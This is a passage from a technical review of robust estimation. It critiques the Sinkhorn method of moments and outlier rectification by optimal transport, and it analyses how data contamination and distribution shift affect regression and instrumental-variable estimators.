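$$\Big(1+\frac\varepsilon2\Delta\Big)\psi=y-at^2-bt-\Big(c+\frac{a\varepsilon}{\gamma_t}\Big).$$

The Laplacian therefore only relabels the intercept. For every sample and every $\lambda$, if SMM returns $(\hat a,\hat b,\hat c)$ without the Laplacian, it returns $(\hat a,\hat b,\hat c-\hat a\varepsilon/\gamma_t)$ with it. The gradient penalty doesn't change this, because the slope of the preliminary curve doesn't depend on its intercept. With the true value $a=3$, the estimated intercept converges to $0.5-3\varepsilon/\gamma_t$ instead of 0.5.

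The blur explains the direction of the shift. In the Sinkhorn distance, the distribution nearest the data is the data with Gaussian jitter added, so SMM fits a curve that satisfies the restrictions on jittered treatments. Jitter of variance $\varepsilon/\gamma_t$ raises the average of $3t^2$ by $3\varepsilon/\gamma_t$, and the intercept falls to compensate. The shift therefore comes from the smoothed distance, not from the Taylor expansion. If the true curve is $\sin t$ and the model allows any amplitude, the objective with the Laplacian gives an amplitude of $1/(1-\varepsilon/2\gamma_t)$ instead of 1. Straight lines do not shift because their second derivative is zero.

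The shift is also in the wrong direction for one natural kind of corruption. Suppose the recorded treatments contain random errors with variance $s^2$, unrelated to everything else. An estimator that ignores these errors gives an intercept of $0.5-3s^2$ in large samples. Correcting for the errors would add $3s^2$, but SMM subtracts a further $3\varepsilon/\gamma_t$.

The proof fails in the appendix, where a lemma shows that the Laplacian of $\psi$ is bounded and wrongly concludes that $\Delta$ acts as a bounded linear operator on the averaged moments. The proof then uses this to bound the corrected moments by a constant times the uncorrected ones. At the true curve, the averaged moments $\mathbb E[\psi h]$ are zero for every $h$, so a linear operator would map them to zero. But the averaged Laplacian is $-(6/\gamma_t)\,\mathbb E[h(Z)]$, which is not zero for every $h$. The average error at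 each instrument value does not determine the average curvature there.

As a result, the objective at the true parameters does not vanish at the rate $1/n$, as the proof requires. Drawing $\varepsilon$ at random doesn't help, because the proof uses the random draw to keep a certain factor from being exactly zero, and the intercept shift is nonzero for every positive $\varepsilon$. The version that Kremer and Schölkopf published at ICML states the same theorem with essentially the same proof.

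The proof also has a less serious gap, because it assumes that the gradient penalty is at least a fixed multiple of $\|h\|_{\mathcal H}^2$. This can fail in an infinite-dimensional kernel class, where rapidly oscillating functions can have norm 1 but be almost zero at every data point, so the penalty on them is almost zero.

Consistency can still be proved without the Laplacian, by a different argument. At the true parameters, the objective is at most the squared norm of the averaged moments divided by $2\lambda$. This bound is of order $1/(n\lambda)$, so it tends to zero under the theorem's condition on $\lambda$. The objective at the estimate is no larger, so the moments there must also tend to zero. This proves convergence, but not the $n^{-1/2}$ rate.

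One remedy is therefore to drop the Laplacian. Another is to let $\varepsilon$ tend to zero as the sample grows, without letting $\lambda/\varepsilon$ fall too quickly. Neither remedy affects the gradient weights, which provide whatever robustness SMM has, because $\varepsilon$ appears in the kernel formula only in the Laplacian and in the ratio $\lambda/\varepsilon$. To keep the intercept error within order $n^{-1/2}$, $\varepsilon/\gamma_t$ must shrink at least that fast.

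The shift may be too small to notice in practice. Kremer and Schölkopf's kernel experiments use values of $\varepsilon$ up to 0.01 with $\gamma_t=1$, and at these settings the intercept moves by at most about 0.03. Even a corrected theorem would apply only to clean samples. If a fixed share of the records is poisoned, SMM may not converge. If it does, the limiting curve depends on the poison, and the theorem does not bound how far that curve lies from the true one.

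## What the experiments on the Sinkhorn method of moments show

Kremer and Schölkopf tested SMM only on simulated data, so they knew the true curves and could measure the errors exactly. In one experiment they corrupted the training treatments. In another they trained on clean data and then attacked the finished model. The appendix adds a standard benchmark with no corruption. In every experiment SMM could move treatments but not outcomes or instruments.

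They compared the kernel version of SMM with three other methods. The variational method of moments (VMM) of Bennett and Kallus weights records by squared residuals where SMM uses slopes. Maximum moment restriction (MMR), which Zhang, Imaizumi and colleagues studied in *Instrumental variable regression via kernel maximum moment loss* (2023), picks the curve that minimises the strongest interaction between the residuals and any instrument function of limited kernel norm. MMR uses no weights, and both SMM and VMM become MMR when the smoothness penalty $\lambda$ is very large. Sieve minimum distance (SMD), a 2003 method by Chunrong Ai and Xiaohong Chen, regresses the residuals on a set of basis functions of the instrument and minimises the squared fitted values.

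### Random treatments in a quadratic problem

The corrupted-data experiment uses a problem from Bennett and Kallus:

$$T=-0.75Z_0+3.5U+0.14\eta_1-0.6,\qquad Y=3T^2-0.5T+0.5-10U+0.1\eta_2 .$$

Here $Z_0$ is uniform between −5 and 5, the instrument is $\sin(\pi Z_0/10)$, and the other random terms are standard normal. The hidden confounder $U$ raises the treatment and lowers the outcome. It appears as $H$ in the first published equation and $U$ in the second, but these must be the same variable, because otherwise there would be no confounding. The learner knows that the curve is quadratic and estimates its three coefficients.

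Kremer and Schölkopf drew 1,000 records, replaced up to 20% of the treatments with uniform random values, and repeated this for 20 training sets. They report that all the methods did about equally well without corruption, with SMM slightly ahead, and that SMM's error grew more slowly as the share of random treatments rose. MMR did worse. They show these results only in a plot of means with standard errors. With 20 runs, the standard error is smaller than the standard deviation between training sets by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, about 4.5.

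The corruption is quite unlike the small perturbations that motivated SMM, because a replaced treatment can take any value in the range of the data. In a sample of 1,000, the treatments typically run from about −13 to 12. If that is the range used, replacing 20% of them moves the data a $W_2$ distance of about 3.7, nearly the clean treatments' standard deviation of 4.1. In the terms of the first section, this is still a mild form of contamination, because the outliers stay within the range of the data.

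### All four methods have the same limit

Since the replacements have nothing to do with the instrument, we can calculate what happens in a very large sample. Let $\tilde T$ be the recorded treatment and $m_2$ the average square of the replacements. Then

$$\mathbb E[\tilde T^2\mid Z]=(1-\beta)\,\mathbb E[T^2\mid Z]+\beta m_2,$$

and the average of $\tilde T$ itself changes in the same way. The outcomes are intact. A quadratic $at^2+bt+c$ therefore satisfies every moment restriction on the corrupted data if $a=3/(1-\beta)$, $b=-0.5/(1-\beta)$ and the intercept absorbs the remaining constant.

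With 20% random treatments, $a$ is 3.75 instead of 3. Apart from SMM's small intercept shift, all four methods converge to this wrong curve, because the restrictions hold exactly there without any reweighting. Any advantage of SMM in this experiment would therefore fade with more data.

By the same calculation, with replacements between −13 and 12, the wrong curve has a mean squared error on clean treatments of about 45 at 5% corruption and about 1,000 at 20%, but the published error axis is marked only up to 60. Sampling variation doesn't explain the gap. With 20% replacements, the average squared treatment rises from about 17 to 24, so a curve of the right shape that matches the average outcome on the corrupted records predicts about 21 too low on clean ones, which alone gives a mean squared error of about 440. Kremer and Schölkopf describe the range of the replacements only as the domain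 of the treatment. They may have used a narrower range, the plot may cut off the curves, or the experiment may have differed from its description in some other way.

### How much the slopes could contribute

In the two-group example of the previous section, SMM's weights differed by a factor of 529. They differ much less here, because the confounder spreads the treatments at each instrument value widely, so that each value covers both flat and steep parts of the curve. At the true curve, the average weight ranges from about 440 to 1,150 across instrument values. When 20% of the treatments are random values between −13 and 12, it ranges from about 730 to 1,300. SMM can therefore make little use of the curve's geometry, and less as more of the data are corrupted.

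Another possible reason SMM beat VMM is that SMM's weights are steadier. Suppose a replacement puts a treatment at 12 for a record with the average outcome, about 53. The residual at the true curve is about −374, and its square is roughly 140,000, or 1,400 times the clean average of 100. The SMM weight of the same record is about 5,100, only 8 times its clean average. A handful of such records could make VMM's weights erratic in a sample of 1,000. If that is the whole reason SMM did better, equal weights might do as well or better. The experiment can't settle this because none of the kernel baselines uses equal weights with a moderate smoothness penalty.

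Random corruption is also easier to withstand than deliberate poisoning. An attacker who controls 5% of the treatments could set them to 12 where the instrument is high and to 0 where it is low. This would add about 7 to the difference in average squared treatment between high and low instrument values, while the clean average varies by only about 19 over the instrument's whole range. The attacker could change the shape of the fitted curve in a chosen direction, whereas random replacements scale it by a known factor. The experiment also doesn't test tampering with outcomes.

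### Tuning and the smoothness penalty

Kremer and Schölkopf chose the settings of each method by computing the MMR objective on a validation set as large as the training set. They do not say whether this set also contained random treatments. If it was clean, the modeller had 1,000 clean records and could have fitted the curve to those alone. If it was corrupted, settings that came close to the wrong curve scored better, because that curve satisfies the corrupted restrictions. Kremer and Schölkopf also chose from 12 combinations of settings for SMM but only 4 for VMM.

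The appendix gives SMM's error for all 12 combinations, but only on uncorrupted data. For each value of $\lambda/\varepsilon$, the table lists the three errors in increasing order, one for each value of $\varepsilon$ from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$.

| $\lambda/\varepsilon$ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 1.16, 1.34, 1.55 |
| $10^{-4}$ | 1.93, 2.25, 3.66 |
| $10^{-2}$ | 3.03, 3.11, 3.29 |
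| 1 | 4.39, 4.40, 4.40 |

A heavier smoothness penalty brings SMM closer to MMR and roughly triples the error. Kremer and Schölkopf conclude that SMM is rather insensitive to $\varepsilon$ and more sensitive to $\lambda$. Within a row, $\varepsilon$ should have almost no effect, because $\lambda/\varepsilon$ is fixed and only the small intercept shift still depends on $\varepsilon$. The gap between 1.93 and 3.66 must come from something else, probably different random training sets or numerical error. Averages over 20 runs can evidently vary by more than 1 for reasons unrelated to the method, so a small advantage on clean data means little.

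The penalty also complicates the comparison with VMM under corruption. Multiplying all the weights by a constant has the same effect on the fitted curve as dividing $\lambda$ by that constant. When 20% of the treatments are random values between −13 and 12, the average squared residual at the true curve rises from 100 to more than 7,000, while SMM's average weight rises by about 40%. The same $\lambda$ is then a far lighter penalty for VMM than it was without corruption. Tuning could compensate only by factors of 100, because the grid is spaced that way. Part of the difference between the methods may therefore come from their effective smoothing.

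### Test-time attacks on a neural network

The other robustness experiment poisons nothing. Kremer and Schölkopf fitted a small neural network to 1,000 clean records with a single instrument and five treatments, which depend on the instrument and the confounder:

$$T=BZ+0.2\,U+\eta_1,\qquad Y=1.5\cos(AT)+0.1\,AT+U+\eta_2 .$$

The entries of $A$ and $B$ are fixed random numbers. The attack on the trained network used the fast gradient sign method, which moves every input coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the loss gradient in that coordinate. Its strength ranged from 0 to 1, and the results were again averaged over 20 training sets.

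Without an attack, the mean squared error was 0.012 for SMM and VMM, 0.014 for MMR and 0.018 for SMD. Least squares, which ignores the instrument, had an error of 0.45. As the attack grew stronger, SMM's error rose less than VMM's or SMD's, but MMR, which uses no information about slopes, was the least sensitive.

The error measure favours flat functions. It compares the network's prediction at the altered treatment with the true curve at the original one, which is appropriate if someone falsifies the recorded treatment while the real treatment stays the same. But even the true curve would have an error under this measure. If an attack moves $AT$ from 0 to 1, the curve's output falls from 1.5 to about 0.91, a squared error of 0.35, while a constant function's output would not change. Interpreting the results fairly would require comparing them with the true curve's error under the same attacks,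 which the paper doesn't report.

Kremer and Schölkopf suggest that MMR did well because it corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$, and strong regularisation generally produces flat functions. If so, heavier regularisation could also explain SMM's lead over VMM, in which case the lead would not be evidence about the effect of geometry. The paper does not report which $\lambda$ the tuning selected for either method, so this explanation cannot be ruled out.

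Their explanation has a gap, however, because the penalty $\lambda$ smooths the instrument function $h$, and neither method penalises the slope of the fitted curve $f$. A smoother $h$ might still flatten the network indirectly, since training would then correct mostly broad patterns in the residuals and the network would learn less fine detail. SMM's geometric terms don't flatten the network either. The gradient penalty uses the slope of the preliminary fit, which stays fixed while the network trains. The Laplacian term vanishes because the network is piecewise linear, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist.

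The design also leaves much of the network's sensitivity undetermined, because one instrument cannot identify a function of five treatments. Suppose the first two entries of $B$ are equal. Then $T_1-T_2$ averages zero at every instrument value, so adding $0.2(T_1-T_2)$ to the true curve leaves all the moment restrictions satisfied. If each treatment's own noise has variance 0.1, this addition raises the clean error by only 0.008. An attack of strength 1 that raises $T_1$ and lowers $T_2$ changes the addition by 0.4, which contributes 0.16 to the squared error if nothing else changes. (With unequal entries, $T_1/B_1-T_2/B_2$ averages zero at every instrument value.) A trained network's behaviour in such directions depends on its starting weights and training details, so networks with the same clean error can differ greatly under attack.

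### Results on the standard benchmark

The appendix benchmark has one treatment, $T=Z+e+\gamma$, and an outcome, $Y=f_0(T)+e+\delta$, where $e$ is the confounder. Kremer and Schölkopf fitted a small network to 1,000 clean records for each of four true curves. The table gives the mean squared errors over 20 training sets.

| True curve | Least squares | MMR | SMD | VMM | SMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
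| Sine | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Absolute value | 1.94 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Step | 0.35 | over 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Straight line | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

SMM is competitive with SMD and VMM but not better overall. MMR clearly beats least squares on only one curve. Its average error on the step curve is above 100, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it produces flat functions. The step goes from 0 to 1, so a constant prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.25, and an average above 100 means at least one fitted network took very large values. Whatever made MMR robust to attacks in the five-treatment problem did not work reliably here.

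In the neural version of SMM, a second network represents the instrument function. On the same benchmark, its errors were between 0.04 and 0.07, about equal to those of DeepGMM and a neural form of functional generalised empirical likelihood, two established estimators that also train one network against another. It needs more computation than they do because its objective contains derivatives. For the absolute-value curve, its error was as high as 0.29 when both $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda/\varepsilon$ were very small, and 0.04 to 0.08 when at least one was large enough. Kremer and Schölkopf take the benchmark results as a sign that SMM's added robustness does not reduce accuracy on clean data. They did not test the neural version on corrupted data or under attack, so its robustness is an assumption.

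### Separating geometry from regularisation

The kernel formula makes a cleaner test fairly easy, since we can change only the weights. We could run the same code with three sets of weights (slope-based, squared residuals and equal), rescale each set to the same average, and fit all three versions to the same training sets. Reporting the error over the whole range of $\lambda$, rather than only at one tuned value, would show whether slope-based weights help at each amount of smoothing. If equal weights do just as well throughout, the geometry does not improve the fit.

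The problem also has to be one where weighting by slope can affect the results. In the quadratic problem, reducing the confounder's coefficient in the treatment equation from 3.5 to 0.35 would make SMM's average weight vary across instrument values by a factor of about 140 instead of 2.6. Linear curves would be a way to check the code, because slope-based and equal weights must then give identical results.

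The choice of corruption matters even more, because the geometric and regularisation explanations differ on where corruption does harm. If geometry explains the results, slope-based weights should help when every treatment has moved slightly and hurt when someone alters outcomes where the curve is flat, as in the two-group example of the previous section. Heavier smoothing gives no reason to expect that reversal. A test with both kinds of corruption, at several sizes and with an attacker who knows the weights, could therefore distinguish the two explanations even if the average errors were similar. The modeller would tune once on trusted data and once on data with the same corruption as the training set.

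For the neural network, the comparison should include an MMR fit and an SMM fit with an explicit penalty on the slope of $f$, adjusted until both fits have the same average slope on clean data. If their errors under attack still differ, flatness alone cannot explain the difference. The comparison should also use at least as many instruments as treatments, so that the restrictions can determine the curve in every direction the attack uses.

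## Moving outliers back towards the rest of the data

Suppose a regression line misses nine records by 1 and a tenth by 100. DRO prepares for distributions in which such losses are larger still, whereas a robust statistician would suspect an error in the tenth record and reduce its influence. In their review of the two fields, Blanchet and colleagues trace this difference to whether the data change before or after the fit. An attacker who contaminated the training data has already moved, so the statistician can look for a favourable correction,

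$$\min_\theta\ \min_{Q\in\mathcal R(\hat P_n)}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)],$$

where the rectification set $\mathcal R(\hat P_n)$ contains the distributions that the data might have had before the attack.

Whether a model should fit a point with a large residual depends on what the point represents. A mistyped house price will not recur, so the model need not fit it, but a flood claim will recur, and an insurer who dismisses it will be short of money. Confusing the two cases causes problems in practice. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied DRO to large real tasks in which some subpopulation becomes more common after training. They found that DRO performed rather poorly and was very unstable, and identified outliers in the training data as one direct cause.

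The order of events makes optimism plausible but does not prove it right. Although the attacker has finished, the statistician still doesn't know which distribution in the set is the clean one, and could reasonably prepare for the worst of them. The game in the review hides this difficulty because the statistician picks the best estimation rule separately for each contaminated distribution, with the clean distribution held fixed. Unless the permitted rules are restricted, the best rule simply returns the right answer whatever the data. Under the usual standard in robust statistics, which the review also describes, the statistician chooses the rule first.

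### Why the transport cost has to be concave

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport*, choose the distribution in a transport ball that gives the lowest loss. The cost of moving a record a distance $t$ is $t^p$ with $p$ between 0 and 1, usually $\sqrt t$, and the ball's radius $\rho$ limits the average cost per record. The Sinkhorn method of moments also minimises over distributions, but it finds the smallest change that satisfies a set of equations rather than the lowest loss within a fixed budget.

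Suppose that, in the opening example, moving a label by one unit removes one unit of absolute loss. With a cost of $\sqrt t$, correcting the outlier removes 100 units of loss at a cost of 10, or 10 units of loss per unit of cost. Correcting an inlier removes 1 unit of loss per unit of cost. With a linear cost, the two ratios are equal. The table shows the best use of a total budget of 10, which corresponds to $\rho=1$ for ten records.

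| Cost of moving a distance $t$ | Nine residuals of 1 | Residual of 100 | Average loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt t$ | unchanged | becomes 0 | 0.9 |
| $t$ | any division of the budget is equally good | any division of the budget is equally good | 9.9 |
| $t^2$ | become 0 | becomes 99 | 9.9 |

With the quadratic cost, moving any record a very small distance adds almost nothing to the transport cost, so the best plan moves all the records the same distance until the inliers reach the line. No budget under this cost corrects the outlier without also moving the inliers. In a simulation by Blanchet and colleagues, a quadratic cost pulled clean and poisoned records towards each other, and the fitted line stayed tilted at every budget shown.

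The general argument takes one line. At a price $\lambda$ for transport, a record with residual $a$ chooses $t$ between 0 and $a$ to minimise

$$a-t+\lambda t^p .$$

This function is concave in $t$, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. The record therefore either stays where it is or moves all the way, and it moves only if its residual is large enough that $a^{1-p}>\lambda$.

Convex costs have a further disadvantage in regression. For the squared loss and $W_2$, replacing the worst case with the best case reverses the sign of the penalty, so the objective becomes the root-mean-square error minus $\rho\|(\theta,-1)\|_*$, or zero if that difference is negative. This objective therefore favours large coefficients, which is undesirable in a robust method.

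A concave cost also changes which attacks count as small. In the example with 100 labels from the first section, moving one label by 50 has an average cost of $0.01\times\sqrt{50}$, or 0.07, while moving every label by 0.5 has a cost of 0.71. The first attack is also the smaller one under total variation, but it is the larger one under $W_2$. A ball of modest radius can therefore contain the clean data even if the outliers are very distant.

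The worst-case method does not share this advantage. With a concave cost, even the absolute loss has an infinite worst case at every positive radius unless the data or the loss is bounded, because the opponent can again move a smaller and smaller share of the data further and further. The best-case method avoids this problem because a loss cannot fall below zero.

### The estimator and the algorithm

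For the centre of a dataset, the loss is the distance $\|\theta-\xi\|$, which without any correction gives the median. Sort the records so that their distances from $\theta$ satisfy $a_1\le\dots\le a_n$. The budget corrects the furthest record first, then the next, until it runs out at some record $k$, of which it can move only a share $\mu$. The objective is what remains:

$$\frac1n\Big[\sum_{i<k}a_i+(1-\mu)\,a_k\Big],\qquad \mu=\frac{n\rho-\sum_{i>k}a_i^p}{a_k^p}.$$

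If the budget covers every record, the objective is zero. Least-absolute-deviation regression has the same formula with $a_i=|y_i-\theta^\top x_i|$ and $\rho$ replaced by $\rho\,\|(\theta,-1)\|_*^p$. (The printed theorem also raises the uncorrected residuals to the power $p$, but the proof does not.) The extra factor appears because a record may move sideways as well as vertically, and a steep line is closer to a point than the vertical gap between them. Correcting a record therefore uses less of the budget when the line is steep.

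The algorithm sorts the records by their current loss, finds the cut-off $k$, takes a small step that reduces the loss of the uncorrected records, and repeats. Since the cut-off depends on the current fit, the algorithm can treat a record as an outlier in one round but not in the next.

This step gives corrected records no influence on the estimate, although the objective gives them some. Moving the estimate towards an outlier means that correcting the outlier uses less of the budget, which leaves more for other records. For a one-dimensional centre, differentiating the objective shows that a corrected record has $p(a_k/a_i)^{1-p}$ times the influence of an uncorrected one, which is at most half when $p=\tfrac12$. The procedure is therefore closer to repeated trimming than to exact minimisation.

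Exact minimisation would be difficult in any case, because the objective is not convex and can have downward cusps where standard rules for computing gradients may fail. For neural networks, Blanchet and colleagues use the same procedure on small batches and describe it as a heuristic.

### Results on simulated data

In the first experiment, clean values come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and poisoned values from one with mean 25. The published losses imply a standard deviation of 2. The table gives the average absolute distance between the estimate and the clean values over 100 trials, with $p=\tfrac12$ and $\rho=0.5$ throughout. The lowest possible average distance is about 1.60.

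| Share of poison | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Rectification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.01 | 1.68 | 1.74 | 1.62 |
| 40% | 10.01 | 2.29 | 2.46 | 1.96 |
| 45% | 11.25 | 2.84 | 3.05 | 2.25 |
| 49% | 12.26 | 4.20 | 4.40 | 2.90 |

Moving a record by 25 has a transport cost of 5, so a budget of 0.5 is enough to move about 10% of the records, and most of the poisoned records stay where they are. Removing the most distant 10% and taking the median of the rest gives losses of 1.62, 1.94 and 2.21 at the first three poisoning levels in a large sample, very close to the published figures. In this experiment, then, the method does what a slightly trimmed median would do. Correcting all the poisoned records at the 45% level takes a budget of about $0.45\times5=2.25$, and the best budget in the tests was near 2.

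The trimmed mean is a weaker baseline than it looks. Blanchet and colleagues point out that it did worse than their method even though it was given the true share of poison. But its losses match those of a rule that cuts this share from each end of the data, when all the poison is at the upper end. Such a rule discards as many clean low values as poisoned high ones, which biases the result upwards. Removing the true share of records furthest from the median would have left almost no poison and given a loss near 1.60 at every poisoning level.

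In the regression experiment, clean records follow $y=0.1-0.8x$ with a little noise. Poisoned records have features centred at 4 instead of 0 and labels 10 units above the line. With $\rho=1.5$, rectification had a clean loss of 0.66 at 20% poison and 0.80 at 45%. The corresponding losses were 1.57 and 1.80 for ordinary least squares, 1.64 and 1.87 for Huber regression, and 1.81 and 1.90 for least absolute deviations. The true line has a loss of 0.16. Rectification's results varied widely, with intervals of about ±0.6.

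The clean loss of 1.81 for least-absolute-deviation regression at 20% poison is puzzling, because an exact fit should stay near the true line. The poisoned records pull on the slope with a force of $0.2\times4=0.8$. If the features have standard deviation 2, as in the first experiment, the clean records can offset a force of up to $0.8\times1.6=1.28$, so the clean loss should be about 0.2. At 30% poison and above, the pull of the poisoned records is larger than the clean records can offset. None of the baselines is a trimmed regression such as TRIM, the closest competitor.

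The objective itself also has a problem at 45% poison. The average transport cost of moving every record onto the true line is about 1.44, but it is only about 1.31 for the line through the centres of the clean and poisoned groups, which has a slope of 1.7. With a budget of 1.5, both lines have an objective of zero, although the second has a clean loss of about 4. Any success at this setting must therefore depend partly on where the algorithm starts and stops. Blanchet and colleagues ran it from ten random starts and kept the run with the best loss, but did not specify whether this was the training objective. Allowing only labels to move should help here, because a line's steepness would no longer reduce the cost of moving records onto it. The average costs would then be about 1.63 for the true line and 1.84 for the other.

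### Results on option prices

The larger test uses real outliers. An option's implied volatility is the amount of fluctuation in the stock's price that the option's market price implies, and traders fit a surface to these values across strike prices and expiry dates. A data provider supplied 1,970 sets of US stock options from 2019 to 2021 that it had found difficult because of outliers. Blanchet and colleagues fitted surfaces to 80% of the options in each set and predicted the rest. They compared rectification at $\rho=0.01$ with ordinary kernel smoothing and with kernel smoothing after a standard rule had removed extreme values.

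| Method | Mean error | Median error | 99.5th percentile of error | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel smoothing | 29.4% | 23.2% | 144% | 20.2 |
| Remove outliers, then smooth | 23.6% | 17.2% | 139% | 7.5 |
| Rectification | 22.5% | 17.0% | 121% | 6.5 |

Most of the improvement over plain smoothing also comes from removing outliers first. Rectification adds little on a typical surface and more on the worst ones. In a second test, on predicting the next trading day, the mean errors were 27.4%, 21.6% and 20.3%, in the same order. The provider reported that it could release 25% more surfaces than with its own method.

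The comparison does not isolate the effect of moving outliers. Rectification uses an absolute loss, which resists outliers even with no budget, while kernel smoothing amounts to least squares. The published comparison does not include rectification with $\rho=0$, which would have separated the effect of the loss from the effect of moving outliers.

A smaller experiment took 17 sets of German index options, multiplied 20% to 40% of the prices by ten, and fitted neural networks. Rectification reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.077 to 0.075 at the lowest level of corruption and from 0.168 to 0.141 at the highest.

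### Is a best case robust at all?

*Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2021) makes a wider case for optimism, focusing on decisions in which some scenarios have an enormous or infinite cost. If one recorded demand is so large that no plan can meet it, every plan has an infinite worst-case cost, and DRO cannot rank them. A favourable formulation can discount that scenario and choose among the plans by their performance in the others. Jiang and Xie also combine both approaches, using DRO to protect performance on new data and the favourable formulation to handle the outliers.

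Another part of their defence is that favourable optimisation reproduces trusted estimators. The median is a neat example. Give each record a weight $\omega_i$ and minimise $\sum_i\omega_i(\theta-\xi_i)^2$ over both $\theta$ and the weights, subject to $\sum_i1/\omega_i=n^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_i\omega_i(\theta-\xi_i)^2\ \ge\ \frac{\big(\sum_i|\theta-\xi_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i1/\omega_i}=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i|\theta-\xi_i|\Big)^2,$$

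with equality when each weight is inversely proportional to the record's distance from $\theta$. The best choice of weights thus turns the squared loss into the absolute loss, whose minimiser is the median.

The drawback is that favourable problems are NP-hard in general, because taking a minimum over distributions usually destroys convexity. *On Tractability, Complexity, and Mixed-Integer Convex Programming Representability of Distributionally Favorable Optimization* (Jiang and Xie, 2024) shows that standard solvers can still handle them once they are reformulated with integer variables.

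Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024), in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, object that this defence is indirect because it shows that best-case formulations resemble estimators that work, but does not derive protection from first principles. They also call such formulations antithetical to robust ones. The inequality behind DRO illustrates the objection. If the clean distribution lies in the set, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the clean loss, but the best-case loss is only a lower bound, so a low best-case loss does not guarantee a low clean loss. The regression line, for example, has an objective of zero but a clean loss of 4.

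Their alternative stays pessimistic but narrows the set. Assume that the clean distribution belongs to a known family $P_\theta$, such as normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean. The set of plausible parameters is

$$\big\{\theta:\ \text{some }Q\text{ satisfies }\mathrm{KL}(\hat P_n\|Q)\le\tau\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{TV}(Q,P_\theta)\le\beta\big\}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler part allows for sampling error and the total variation part for corruption. The probability of missing the true parameter falls roughly as $e^{-\tau n}$. Chan and colleagues prove that any confidence set with this guarantee that varies continuously with the data must contain theirs. (For continuous data, their own set needs a very slight enlargement before the guarantee holds.)

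Without an assumed family of distributions, the set contains every distribution that keeps a share $1-\beta$ of the observed data and puts the rest at a single arbitrary point. The worst case is then infinite if the loss is unbounded. Even with a bounded loss, the formulation tends to emphasise records with large losses. Chan and colleagues conclude that DRO emphasises outliers because it usually assumes nothing about the clean distribution, and so provides no basis for treating any record as false.

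Assuming a family of distributions lets a cautious decision discount the outliers without any optimism. Suppose 70% of a very large dataset follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and 30% follows one with mean 5, both with variance 1, and $\beta=0.3$. With $\tau=0$, the plausible means form a small region around 0, so a cautious decision only has to guard against means in that region. A mean of 5 is excluded because it would require 70% corruption, which is more than $\beta$ allows, and the overall average of 1.5 is excluded because it fits neither group.

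For one-dimensional families with symmetric, log-concave densities, Chan and colleagues also recover a version of Huber's estimator. The interval around it has the smallest width that can satisfy the guarantee in the worst case. Their set can be smaller, but it is harder to compute and may consist of separate pieces. In one example with 10% corruption, their set runs from −2 to −0.83 and from 0.83 to 2, while Huber's interval covers −2 to 2.

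Best-case methods seem to depend on such assumptions too. The review by Blanchet and colleagues cites a theorem in which a best-case estimator of the mean achieves the optimal error rate under total variation contamination. The estimator's rectification set contains only "resilient" distributions, whose means change little when a small share of the probability is deleted. The review leaves open the corresponding question for Wasserstein contamination. The concave transport ball has no such restriction, and the rectification paper proves formulas for the objective but no bound on the estimation error. The results of Chan and colleagues concern total variation, so they don't provide such a bound, and the link to Huber's estimator covers only one-dimensional location problems.

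### Real but rare records

Rectification uses its budget whether or not the data have been corrupted. With the budget of 0.5 from the first simulation, it would move about 28% of the records in a clean sample from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. This does not harm the estimated centre, because the distribution is symmetric and the corrections on the two sides cancel.

Skewed data have no such protection. Suppose genuine insurance claims follow an exponential distribution with an average of £1,000 and a median of £693. With a budget of 0.16, where distance is measured in thousands of pounds, the algorithm moves the largest 10% of the claims and its estimate falls to about £600. An insurer who set aside that much per claim would run out of money. Part of the shortfall arises because the absolute loss estimates the median rather than the average, and moving the large claims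 lowers the estimate further.

In regression, the same thing can happen to a minority group. If a tenth of the houses in a dataset are in a district where prices follow a different pattern, the method may move them onto the majority's line and predict their prices badly. Meanwhile, it would leave poison placed close to the line, like that of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues, where it is and use its budget to move genuine records with larger residuals.

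No choice of transport cost can always separate a real sale at an extraordinary price from an invented one, because the two may be identical in the data. However, the method lists the records it has moved, so a modeller can check those sales against the land registry before deciding whether to keep the correction.

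## Separating contaminated training data from later distribution shift

A lender may fit a model to data in which some borrowers lied about their incomes, and then use the model in a recession. To handle the lies, the lender can be optimistic and discount records that fit the model badly, but preparing for the recession requires pessimism about future data. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas use separate methods for the two problems in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*.

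Their attacker is the strong one, who reads the clean sample and then overwrites a share $\beta$ of the records. The model must afterwards do well on every distribution within $W_1$ distance $\rho$ of the clean one:

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,W_1(Q,P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta,\xi)].$$

This ball is centred on the unobserved clean distribution $P$, so its radius $\rho$ has to cover only the later shift. The balls in earlier sections were centred on the training data, so their radius had to cover the contamination.

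Li and colleagues propose two checks for any method that claims to handle both contamination and distribution shift. It should reduce to ordinary learning with outliers when there is no shift ($\rho=0$), and to ordinary DRO when there is no contamination ($\beta=0$). They argue that many earlier proposals fail at least one check. For example, some methods leave a share of the data out when they measure the transport distance, so that a few distant outliers need not enlarge the ball. These methods fail the first check, because their worst case emphasises the largest losses even as $\rho$ tends to zero.

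Suppose the clean relation is $y=2x+e$, with $x$ and $e$ standard normal, and an attacker overwrites 4% of the records with $x=50$ and $y=0$. The modeller expects features to shift later by up to $\rho=0.1$. On clean data, absolute-loss DRO without an intercept would give a slope of about 1.87. On the poisoned data it gives 0, because a positive slope predicts far too large a $y$ at $x=50$. A ball around the poisoned data needs a radius of about 2 to cover the attack, and the larger penalty that comes with this radius doesn't help. The aim is to recover a slope close to 1.87 from the poisoned data.

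### Two alternating updates

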